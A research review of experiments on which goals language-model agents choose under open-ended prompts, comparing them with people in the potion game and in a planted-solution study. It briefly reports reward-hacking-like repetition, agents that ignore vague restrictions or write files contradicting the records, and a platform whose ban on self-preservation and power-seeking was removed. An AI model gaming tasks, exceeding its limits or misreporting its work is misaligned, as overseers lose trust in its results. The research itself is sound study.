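The subject a model writes about by default may not be the one it would choose if offered alternatives. Kwon and Zou found that it isn't a good guide to ability either. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but it does not necessarily do worse than the other model families on legal benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and they tested whether the free essays reflect one. They had a model write questions that might have prompted the essays, then mixed 20 of these with 180 real questions from Quora. The models had to choose one question from each pair and answer it. Nearly all the models favoured the questions derived from the essays over every category of real question. This suggests that the subjects of the essays weren't just an accident of one prompt.

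The result has other possible explanations. The 20 questions were synthetic, unlike the 180, so a model may respond to some quality of machine-written questions that has little to do with their subject. The order of the options also strongly affected some models' choices. In a similar test with work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues correct for this statistically, but we can learn very little about the tasks from a model that nearly always takes the first option.

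None of this requires the models to enjoy anything, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether they do. In the philosophical runs of Szeider's experiment, the agents wrote at length about their own consciousness, which makes the question harder to avoid. Szeider, who is agnostic about whether models have experiences, asked each model to rate itself on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 10 (full sapience, comparable to a human's). GPT-5, o3 and Grok rated themselves 1, Opus averaged 5.3, and Gemini and Sonnet averaged 8.3.

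Szeider then swapped the histories, so that each model continued from the record of another model's run and rated "itself". The correlation between raters was only 0.23, and the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9. Raters should have roughly agreed if the ratings tracked something in the agent that produced the history. GPT-5 gave low ratings to nearly everything, and Sonnet gave high ones. Whether the agent had built projects or philosophised did not predict its rating either. The ratings seem to reflect how each model has learned to talk about such questions far more than anything that happened during the run.

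In a follow-up, Szeider tested whether the models' reports of their own states respond to wording alone. Four models, among them GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason, so the task was impossible. The agent rated how aversive its situation was from 1 to 7 with each tool call, and the ratings rose as failures accumulated. Some agents also had a tool that supposedly cleared their "internal buffers" and restored equilibrium, but it only returned a message saying it had worked. After using it, agents lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, while a neutral tool that reported the system's status had little effect.

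The models may only have been writing what suited the latest message. Szeider also allows that the message may have changed some internal state, which the models then reported accurately, as a patient might after taking a placebo. It's impossible to tell from behaviour alone which is right. Either way, the ratings fell while the task remained as impossible as before, so Szeider concludes that the ratings can't be used as evidence about the task.

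## How much the wording of the prompt changes the choice

Nachkov and colleagues called their small agent "very sensitive" to its prompt. Kozachek and Srivastava concluded nearly the opposite after 2,400 runs with ten models, in which the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Both can be right, because people change prompts in very different ways. They may reword the prompt, point the agent to some files, ask it to explore, give it an aim, name a task, or tell it that it is something other than an assistant. Naming a task greatly changes what the agent does, while some of the other changes have little effect.

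### Five prompts and four folders

Kozachek and Srivastava built four folders, including the budget folder described earlier. The other three hold records for planning hospital wards, putting together a college's course catalogue and monitoring a town's waterways. All four contain unfinished work, and the records determine how to resolve it correctly.

The agent received one of four system prompts:

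- "Do what you want."
- "Explore the environment and decide what to do."
- "You have no assigned task."
- "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory."

Only the last of the four prompts names a task, and Kozachek and Srivastava treat the others as open-ended. Each model ran 15 times with every combination of prompt and folder, for up to 50 turns per run. They later added 600 runs with a fifth prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." They call this prompt "directed" because it specifies where to look but not what to do.

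Fixed rules give each turn one of nine labels. Exploration, which includes listing and reading files, made up 84.1% of turns, and about a third of that was rereading. Reflection made up 6.2%, creating artifacts (such as reports) 3.7%, running code 3.0%, and the agent setting itself a task 1.1%. The other four labels (stopping or refusing, testing the sandbox's limits, invalid commands, and communication) add up to about 2%.

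Kozachek and Srivastava count a run as productive if at least one turn created an artifact or set a task. This is a crude measure, since an empty file counts as much as a good report. They therefore also sort runs by the files the agent had written by the end:

- **Idle:** the agent wrote no file and ran until it hit a limit.
- **Stopped after reading:** it wrote no file, but read at least five of the records and then chose to finish.
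- **Boilerplate:** every file was very short, generic or without any detail from the records.
- **Grounded:** at least one file made claims that one can check against the records, and none was wrong.
- **Contradicting:** at least one file made a claim that conflicts with the records.

### Reading without acting

With the open-ended prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced an artifact or a self-chosen task in only 18.7%. Most runs (80.3%) were idle, and 9.3% were grounded. With the explicit task, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%.

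The rise in production isn't surprising, since the task was explicitly to write a file. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude from the fall in reading that agents summarised files they hadn't read, which is a failure if someone relies on the summary. But the task was to write a short summary of the files in a directory, and an agent could write a passable one from the README and the file names.

The agents had no command for contacting a user, so a run counts as idle even if the agent would have asked a question. In 32.4% of open-ended runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction or clarification. Some of these runs might have ended with a sensible question in an office, where the agent could have asked someone.

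In an earlier study, Kozachek had given the same ten models the same four prompts in a nearly empty sandbox, for 1,000 runs in all. The table shows the percentage of productive runs in each setting:

| Model | Nearly empty sandbox, open-ended prompts | Folders of records, open-ended prompts | Folders of records, directed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 98.7 | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 33.9 | 60.0 |
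| Claude Sonnet 4 (4.5 for the directed prompt) | 10.7 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 18.3 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Small | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Within each column, the models range from zero to at least 77%. Adding the records hardly changed the average, which was 16.0% in the sandbox and 18.7% in the folders, and the order of the models stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.79). But Claude Sonnet 4 rose by 22 points and Llama fell by 15. The records had a much clearer effect on what the models wrote about their situation. In the sandbox, they said they needed an instruction in only 1.2% of runs, perhaps because there was no work that anyone might have wanted done.

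A productive model doesn't necessarily do useful work. Over half of Apertus's open-ended runs ended in boilerplate. A typical Llama run mostly listed directories, but also created four empty folders and wrote `new_file.txt` three times. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose a model for advising applicants and picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive, which wrote few files but none that contradicted the records.

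### The same freedom in other words

Kozachek and Srivastava mostly report the three open-ended prompts together, but their figures for the budget folder allow a rough comparison. With "Do what you want.", 28 of 150 runs (18.7%) were productive. The rate for all three prompts together was 18.9%, so the other two must have averaged about 19%. Those two, one telling the agent to explore and the other telling it there is no task, could still differ from each other.

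They also tested rewordings directly, using two of the small models. Each model ran ten times per folder with each sentence, which gives the following numbers of productive runs out of 40:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 38 | 1 |
| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 35 | 5 |
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 17 | 2 |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 32 | 6 |

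The prompt's wording seemed to strongly affect how much Llama produced, but the kind of work stayed the same. Llama was about half as productive with "No task has been assigned to you." as with the other sentence that says there is no task. With every wording, the only files Llama wrote were boilerplate, and Qwen either wrote nothing or wrote something grounded in the records.

Results also vary when the wording stays the same. When Kozachek and Srivastava ran "Do what you want." in the budget folder a second time, Llama's production rose from 53% to 100% and Apertus's from 73% to 100%. So if Llama rises from 53% to 80% or even 100% after a rewording, that doesn't show that the new wording caused the rise. The low result for "No task has been assigned to you." is stronger evidence that wording matters, because that sentence gave Llama its lowest rate in all four folders.

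Rewording the prompt had larger effects on some other measures. In the course catalogue folder, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with "Do what you want.", in none with one rewording, and in all with another. In the nearly empty sandbox, one model tested the limits of its environment about three times per run with the original prompts and almost never with the rewordings. So whether a model seems sensitive to rewording depends a lot on what the researcher measures.

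Agents given the same prompt can also do very different things over a long run. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents using Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent had a body, some blocks and notes that carried over from hour to hour. The prompt named no activity, although a file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored. One agent tried bowling and basketball, spelled its name in blocks and tested whether jumping made its throws go higher. Another spent most of its time laying out shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform.

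The second agent had not recorded how to jump onto platforms, and it still failed to reach one when Cloos and colleagues later gave it specific goals. An early accident can shape what an agent does for many hours, so we would learn very little about two prompts by comparing one long run of each.

#### Formatting and framing

Concern about wording goes back to research on accuracy. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that formatting details such as spacing and separators could greatly change how well language models did on tasks with known answers. Those models are now long out of date, and the study measured accuracy, not which tasks models choose.

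In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues found that models' choices shifted systematically when the prompt presented a decision as a currency exchange instead of a resource allocation. The two prompts describe different kinds of situations, so they differ in more than format. The study covered economic decisions with set options, so it doesn't show that framing would change the work an agent picks when left alone.

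### Pointing to the files

The directed prompt, which asked what needed doing, made little difference to the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could run in both conditions. The models produced something in 19% of directed runs and 17% of open-ended ones. They mentioned at least one piece of unfinished work in 59% of directed runs, compared with 72% of open-ended ones, but did any of that work in only 3.1% of directed runs and 4.3% of open-ended ones.

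Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very differently, working on at least one pending item in 87% of its directed runs. It left a grounded file in 47% of them and a file that contradicted the records in 35%. In 97% of these runs it wrote that it needed an instruction, but it usually went ahead anyway.

The new model or its different setup seems to explain this activity much better than the wording of the directed prompt does. Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original panel's Sonnet 4, which the provider had stopped offering, and it ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Kozachek and Srivastava gave it the old prompt, "Do what you want.", in the budget folder, it left grounded files in 47% of runs and contradicting files in 40%, almost the same as with the directed prompt. This check covered only 15 runs in one folder.

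The comparison also suggests that the main result may not hold for current systems. The panel is mostly small models and older or cheaper versions of large ones. Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, already did far more when given the same freedom, but it also made more mistakes.

### Asking the agent to explore

In these folders, asking agents to explore can't have made them much more likely to read the records. Agents read them in 96.9% of runs across the three open-ended prompts, so even if every agent told to explore had read them, the average for the other two prompts would still be over 95%.

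This seems to conflict with Nachkov and colleagues' finding that their agent did not list or read files unless its system prompt encouraged it to. The order of the steps may explain the difference. Their agent had to write its task before it could open any files. Kozachek and Srivastava's agent had no task to write first, and most of its commands were for handling files, so reading them was the obvious thing to do.

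Asking an agent to explore doesn't ensure that it explores well. Ye and colleagues told agents to gather as much useful information as they could within 100 steps, and still found large gaps in what the agents discovered.

### Naming the task

The explicit summary task had the largest effect in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, and evidence suggests that newer models also depend on a clear goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four scaffolds. The researchers wrote several versions of each of 48 tasks, leaving part of the instructions vague or missing. For example, one full task asked for the number of lines in a file. A vaguer version asked for a suitable summary, and another named the file without saying what to produce.

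When the goal was vague or missing, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions. Huang and colleagues scored every version against the original task, so an agent that wrote a good summary instead of counting lines would have failed. They also left agents' questions unanswered and counted a run as incomplete if the agent stopped to ask one. The result shows how much these agents depended on full instructions to do the intended work, but they may still have done something useful without them.

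Other omissions had different effects. When the instructions left the context unclear, such as which data source to use, agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run, perhaps because they had to search for the missing information. When restrictions were vague or missing, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73.0 percentage points.

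*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar contrast in software maintenance tasks. The experiment varied the instructions while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. Ambiguity about which system to change accounted for most of the actions on the wrong one, while hints about how much damage an action could do had little effect. The effect of rewording a prompt thus depends less on how many words change than on whether the change removes the goal, the target or a limit.

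### Giving an aim without a task

People can also give an agent a general aim and let it choose the task. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations. It could then adopt the draft and start another round, or declare that it was finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

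In "freedom" runs, the instructions set no goal and included the line "What you do with these tools is entirely up to you." In "improvement" runs, the model's task was to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. In a third set of runs, its task was to make itself happier. Each model ran three times with each set of instructions.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depended more on the model than on the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each declared itself finished in all nine of its runs, usually after a few rounds, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. But the instructions strongly affected some models. The four models other than Claude finished in nine of 12 freedom runs, three of 12 happiness runs and one of 12 improvement runs. Grok-4 finished all three of its freedom runs but none of its improvement runs, which ended when they reached the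 context length limit.

Each combination was run only three times, so the figures for a single model are uncertain. The freedom instructions also said that stopping immediately was acceptable, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, "become better" has no obvious end point, so it isn't surprising that several models kept going.

More activity did not mean more improvement. Stroganov took 20 of the changes GPT-4o had adopted in improvement runs and generated new answers with the prompts from before and after each change. A blind judge could not reliably tell which answer was better in any of the 20 cases. One of Grok-4's changes only added the words "health literacy" to a list, although Grok-4 wrote in its explanation that this was "a genuine step forward".

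The aim also affected what the models wrote. Of the 18 final prompts from the happiness runs, 14 had a philosophical tone, and none described the model as a generic assistant. The freedom and improvement prompts were much more alike in subject and tone. No model chose to pursue its own happiness in the freedom runs, so asking for happiness redirected the models, while asking them to improve mostly made them continue for longer.

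### Changing what the agent is told it is

None of Kozachek and Srivastava's prompts describes what kind of thing the agent is. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) changed that description during an experiment with six agents, which had internet access, long-term memory and a budget. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemma model. The scaffold woke them regularly, even if nobody had written to them. The experiment had been running for about twelve weeks when the researchers reported on it.

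The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform. Its default prompt described them as personal assistants, included the sentence "You have no independent goals", and told them not to pursue self-preservation, resources or power. The prompt also led them to stay silent when idle. In the first weeks, they mostly replied to people or to each other.

In late April 2026, Masumori and colleagues removed the ban on independent goals and the habit of staying silent. They described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world" instead of as an assistant. They also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the conversation records that the agent read.

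Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, and spontaneous Discord messages came to outnumber replies. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Over the whole experiment, the agents took on projects that nobody had assigned. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another collected its essays into a book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5.

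This is the most dramatic change in the evidence on wording, but it's unclear how much of it came from the new role. An instruction to stay silent when idle suppresses the messages that Masumori and colleagues counted, so removing it could have increased the count even if the agents had kept describing themselves as assistants. The researchers also merged each agent's separate conversations into one record around the same time and kept adding tools and background processes. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from the rest.

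The high share of spontaneous messages in their later figures may partly result from how they define spontaneous. In May, they replaced the agents' starting budgets with an allowance of $15 a day, and the total number of messages fell while the spontaneous share stayed high. In a quieter channel, a message is less likely to come within 15 minutes of another, so it is more likely to count as spontaneous. The steep rise in April came before this change, so the quieter channel can't explain it.

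A cleaner test would change only the sentence that states the agent's role and keep the model, tools and permission to act the same. Until someone runs it, Kozachek and Srivastava's finding that small changes of wording matter little shouldn't be extended to changes of role.

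## How agents' choice of goals compares with people's

Few experiments show whether a person would choose more imaginative goals than an agent that writes one prime checker after another. Two have compared people with models. Molinaro and colleagues had both play the potion game mentioned earlier, in which the player picks from six goals. Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked both to invent their own ways to pass the time.

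### How the potion game works

Each attempt to brew a potion is one trial, and a flask fills if the player adds the right ingredients in the right order. Every potion has one correct recipe, which never changes. Four of the potions need two ingredients and the other two need four. The player always has four ingredients to choose from and can use each only once, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible two-ingredient recipes and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible four-ingredient recipes.

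One long recipe is two of the short recipes in sequence, and another potion uses the finished products of the same two. A player who notices this can skip a lot of guessing. The remaining long recipe looks just as hard but has no such shortcut, and nothing on the screen shows which recipes have one.

The game begins with 12 practice trials, two per potion. In the next 144 trials, the player can choose any potion. The player then takes a surprise test, making each potion four times without feedback, as well as two new potions whose recipes follow from the others. Players get no reward for learning recipes.

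The game was originally designed to study people. In 2024, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, used it to find out why people choose the goals they do. Ordinary learning progress, meaning a recent rise in the success rate, stays at zero until the first success. It therefore can't explain why someone keeps working on a potion after several failures. The researchers proposed another measure, based on how much of the puzzle is left:

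latent learning progress = 1 − (recipes tried ÷ possible recipes)

The measure falls from 1 to 0.5 after six different failed attempts at a potion with a short recipe, although the success rate is still zero. It drops to zero once the player finds the recipe. The measure explained people's choices of goals better than ordinary learning progress did, though people differed in their strategies.

The later study compared the same 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to behave like a human participant. The models played a text version, and each prompt listed all the earlier trials. GPT-5 used its lowest reasoning setting. Newer models have since replaced the four general-purpose ones.

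### Measuring how widely a player chooses

Molinaro and colleagues measure the spread of a player's choices by their entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of free trials spent on potion i, and a potion the player never chose adds nothing to the sum. If the player always picks the same potion, its share is 1 and

H = −1 × ln 1 = 0

If the player picks all six equally often, each share is 1/6 and

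H = −6 × (1/6) × ln(1/6) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

Values in between are easier to read as e^H, the number of equally frequent goals that would have the same entropy. This number is 1 in the first case and 6 in the second.

Entropy doesn't depend on the order of choices. A player who makes one potion 24 times, then the next one 24 times, and so on, scores 1.79, but a player who switches potion on every trial can get the same score. So it helps to also measure how often a player repeats the previous choice. The first player does so on 138 of 143 trials, or about 97%, and the second never does.

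The averages from the revised version of the study are:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Same potion as last trial | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Choices of two-ingredient potions | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Success in free trials | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
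| Success in test, same six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Success in test, two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

People's entropy corresponds to about 5.3 equally frequent goals, Gemini's to 4.5 and GPT-5's to 1.1.

### Why sticking with one potion pays until the test

GPT-5 succeeded far more often than people in the free trials but far less often in the test. A rough calculation shows how both can happen. If a player guesses at random but never repeats a failed recipe, then after two practice guesses they will fail an average of 3.75 more times before finding a given short recipe, and about 9.6 more times before finding a given long one.

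If this player finds one short recipe and then repeats it, about 140 of the 144 free trials succeed, or 97%. In the test, the player knows one recipe out of six and scores about 17%, plus any lucky guesses. A player who instead learns all six recipes can expect 4 × 3.75 + 2 × 9.6 ≈ 34 failures, so at most about 76% of the free trials succeed. This player then gets everything right in the test. (Using the hidden structure would reduce the number of failures.)

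GPT-5 played much like the first player and Gemini like the second. In about half its runs, GPT-5 had a success rate of essentially 100% in the free trials, so it probably chose a potion it had already made in practice. Finding one wouldn't take much luck, because random guessing produces at least one success in practice about 60% of the time. Qwen followed the same pattern less efficiently.

Molinaro and colleagues describe this behaviour as reward hacking, which usually means exploiting a scoring rule in a way its designer didn't intend. That label seems a little unfair, because the prompt explained how to make potions but didn't mention learning all the recipes. If the aim is to fill flasks, repeating a recipe that works is a sensible choice, much like the greedy choices models make in simpler experiments with a few options of unknown value. The result still shows what aim GPT-5 inferred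 when none was stated.

Claude's behaviour is harder to defend. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often. It chose two-ingredient potions about as often as people did, but only because of which potion was listed first. In about half the runs, it had essentially no successes in 144 free trials. Even random guesses at a long recipe would fail 144 times in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so Claude must have kept repeating recipes that its prompt listed as failures.

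Centaur switched potions more often than people but learned very little, which shows that high entropy isn't enough for good exploration.

Gemini came closest to people. Its rate of repeating a potion and its preference for easier ones did not differ significantly from people's, although its choices were significantly less varied. It also tested ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen (first with second, then first with third, and so on) less often than people did, an average of 3.6 times compared with 13.4.

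### What changes the pattern

Molinaro and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt and settings. The table shows goal entropy in each condition, with a dash where they didn't run the model:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.70 | 0.04 | – | 0.73 | – |
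| Student persona | 1.56 | 0.08 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Acrobatics instead of potions | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Invented words | 1.45 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.34 |
| Temperature 0 | 1.30 | – | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

#### Reasoning before each choice

In the first variation, the models reasoned for up to 100 words before each answer. Gemini's choices became about as varied as people's, but it repeated the previous potion only 30% of the time, well below the human rate. Qwen went from roughly one effective goal to two, and its test score doubled to 38%. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, although its test score rose to 32%.

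So reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more exploratory. It may just help the model pursue the goal it has already inferred. For GPT-5, that goal seems to have been to fill as many flasks as possible.

#### Playing a student

The persona prompt described the model as a university student in a psychology study for course credit, who wants to do their best and answer honestly. The description changed while the game and the available actions stayed the same, so this is fairly close to the test missing from the experiment with "artificial life" agents.

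The student persona had almost no effect on the goals that GPT-5 and Qwen chose, but it made Gemini less like the students it was supposed to imitate. With the persona, Gemini began to cycle through the potions. It completed 10.3 full cycles per run on average, compared with 1.6 without the persona and 2.0 for people. Its overall entropy barely changed, so measuring only entropy would not have revealed this.

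Other roles could still have larger effects. The prompt told the model who it was but not what such a person might want from the game, and the instruction to "do your best" could even encourage a model to keep filling flasks. A model told that it gets bored easily or expects an exam might choose differently.

#### New words and less randomness

Two other variations kept the game's structure but changed its vocabulary. In one, the player learned acrobatic moves made up of actions such as "tuck" and "arch". In the other, the potions and ingredients had invented names such as "dax" and "blicket". GPT-5, Claude and Qwen still repeated themselves heavily.

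The wording had little effect on the overall pattern, as Molinaro and colleagues conclude, but it did affect some measures. In the acrobatics version, Claude's success rate in the free trials rose from 7% to 45%, while Gemini's entropy fell from 1.51 to 1.02, or from about 4.5 effective goals to 2.8. Gemini still scored 96% in the test, so it had learned nearly all the moves and must have spent its spare trials on fewer of them.

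Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among likely continuations. The main experiment used a temperature of 1. At 0, where a model almost always picks the most probable continuation, Centaur's entropy fell from 1.41 to 0.01. Most of its variety had apparently come from random sampling. Gemini's choices stayed fairly varied at 0, so its switching between potions seems to have depended much more on the history in its prompt.

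#### Playing through the screen

The text version might have put the models at a disadvantage or changed how they interpreted the game. To check this, Molinaro and colleagues rebuilt the original website and had GPT-5.4, a newer model that can operate a computer, play the game there with the same instructions people had received.

GPT-5.4 had an entropy of 0.30 and repeated the previous potion 84% of the time. It succeeded in only 27% of free trials, because it often repeated choices regardless of whether they worked. Using the human format therefore didn't make the model choose as people did. But this experiment also used a different model and reasoning setting from the GPT-5 experiment, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the website. GPT-5.4 may also have failed some trials because it had trouble reading or operating the screen.

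### When the goals are not on a list

Lu and colleagues had people write their own goals, whereas players of the potion game can only choose among goals that someone else has written. They showed 176 people a list of objects in an imagined living room and told them to use the objects to pass the time. Each person wrote at least three tasks, with a goal and a scoring system for each.

The researchers varied what was in the room. Some lists had 32 objects, while others left out seven of the more entertaining ones, such as dice and a basketball. Some lists included another person, and the rest had a mannequin instead.

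GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the same exercise under two conditions. In one it received only the instructions and the list. In the other it also received one participant's psychological profile, which included scores for personal values and for how systematically or intuitively that person thinks.

The model's tasks differed from people's in both conditions:

- Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's tasks, 3% of the model's tasks without a profile and 5% with one.
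- Music was the subject of 1% of people's tasks, but 13% of the model's without a profile and 11% with one.
- When the room contained another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, compared with 29% for the model without a profile and 24% with one.

When GPT-4o was given a profile, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. Independent raters who didn't know who had written each task judged these tasks more mentally demanding and less physically demanding than people's. The tasks resemble the contemplative essays that Wang and colleagues collected, even though GPT-4o had a room full of physical objects to work with.

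#### What the profiles did

People who valued openness to change over tradition and security wrote tasks that raters found more novel and more fun. Lu and colleagues gave the model written profiles of such values to test whether it could act on them as people do, and they conclude that it could not.

The profiles clearly did not make the model's tasks more social or domestic, but this does not show that the model ignored them. A list of value scores doesn't include activities such as pillow fights, so the model could have used the scores and still written mostly about music. A more direct test would compare the model's tasks for people with high and low openness, to see whether they differ in the same way as those people's own tasks.

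#### More fun, but less typical

Raters also found the model's tasks more novel and slightly more fun than people's. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings encourages models to propose engaging tasks, whereas a real person might tidy up or rest.

However, the comparison probably favoured the model. Raters saw all 575 tasks that people had written, but only the first task the model wrote for each profile. If people put their best idea first and struggled to think of a third, counting their later tasks would lower their average. The raters also judged written descriptions and never tried the activities, so a fluent writer had an advantage.

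The result still matters for systems that use a language model to judge which problems are interesting. People may enjoy reading a model's ideas even if they would rarely choose to act on them.

### Are people the right standard?

The text format explains less of the difference between people and models in the potion game than one might expect. Besides testing the website version, Molinaro and colleagues limited how many earlier trials the models could see, since people have to rely on memory. When the models could see as few as 12 trials, they performed worse, but their choice of goals hardly changed.

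Differing motives are a more serious problem for the comparison. A student who has made the same potion 50 times is probably bored and may suspect that a test is coming. The game gave no reason to learn all the recipes, so people must have brought their own. A model can produce text about boredom, but nothing in this setup makes the fiftieth success less appealing than the first. The difference in behaviour is real, but it doesn't show that the models were unable to explore. A control in which they were told to learn every recipe would have helped show whether they lacked the ability or just the aim.

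It also isn't obvious that 50 runs of one model should vary as much as 175 people do. A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs that variety because people's habits differ, but someone who uses an agent to organise files may prefer it to behave the same way every time. Not every model lacked variety, either. Gemini's runs varied more in goal entropy than people did, with a standard deviation of 0.27 against 0.14, though nearly all its runs did equally well in the test.

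Molinaro and colleagues say that matching people isn't always desirable, and another of their experiments illustrates this. Players fill a fishing net with one kind of sea animal and lose the contents if they switch to another. People tend to stick with their first choice for longer than is optimal. Gemini had about the same bias and filled about as many nets. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, although the order of the options changed every round.

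If an agent has to prepare for unknown future tasks, Gemini's 99% in the potion test is better than people's 64%, whether or not Gemini chose its goals the way people did. If the agent only has to keep producing something that already works, GPT-5's repetition would be efficient. Claude's repetition of failed recipes would be a fault in either case.

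## Whether agents investigate their surroundings without being told to

The potion game gave players little to inspect. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would investigate something nobody had mentioned. They left complete task solutions where agents were likely to come across them. The agents usually saw the solutions but usually didn't use them.

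Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents lack environmental curiosity, which concerns only observations that are both unexpected and relevant to the task. This excludes files the agent was looking for and odd files unrelated to the task. A planted solution clearly meets both conditions. The researchers made it obvious deliberately, because they reasoned that an agent that ignores a file labelled as the solution would probably miss subtler hints.

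### Planting the solution

The experiment used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 80 command-line tasks, such as processing data or administering a system. In SWE-Bench Verified, the agent edits code to fix real bugs reported on GitHub. AppWorld simulates everyday apps.

For the first two benchmarks, Engländer and colleagues put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

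Three things were then recorded about each run. The agent "discovered" the solution if one of its commands made the solution appear in its context, for example in a list of files. It "interacted" with the solution if it ran a command that referred to it, such as one to read or execute the file. It passed if it completed the task.

Each agent normally attempted each task ten times. The measures discovery@k, interaction@k and pass@k estimate the probability that the event happens in at least one of k attempts, and all three use the same formula:

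average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number in which the event happened, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The fraction is the chance that the event happened in none of k attempts picked at random from the n.

Suppose an agent interacted with the solution in three of its ten attempts at one task. Then:

- interaction@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30
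- interaction@2 = 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.53
- interaction@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92
- interaction@10 = 1, since any ten attempts must include the three

With ten attempts per task, interaction@10 is the share of tasks on which the agent interacted with the solution at least once. It can be high even if the agent ignores the solution in most runs.

### Seen but not used

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model discovered the solution, and then the percentage in which it interacted with the solution. The models are OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned on command-line tasks.

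| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 / 37.1 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 79.7 / 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 / 17.4 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 93.9 / 14.8 |
| AppWorld | 97.5 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The gap between seeing the solution command and calling it is largest in AppWorld, where GPT-OSS-120B saw the command's description in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%. The system prompt ordered the agent to open the help page first, so the high discovery rate isn't a sign of exploration. In one run, where the task was to message some contacts, the agent copied out the list of apps, including "solution", and went straight to the phone app.

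Planting the solutions didn't help much because agents rarely used them. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench.

The interaction rate is a rough measure. It counts any command that names the solution, even if the agent doesn't then follow the solution. It could also miss an agent that prints every file in a folder with one command, since that command may not name the solution file.

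The benchmarks also came with different instructions, so the environments may not explain all of the differences between their results. The SWE-Bench prompt lists five steps for fixing the bug, from finding the relevant code to checking edge cases, none of which calls for opening a stray script. The Terminal-Bench prompt told the agent that it "must investigate every file you discovered". GPT-OSS-120B's 37.1% is therefore the rate at which it opened or ran the solution when told to investigate every file, not the rate at which it investigates without being told to.

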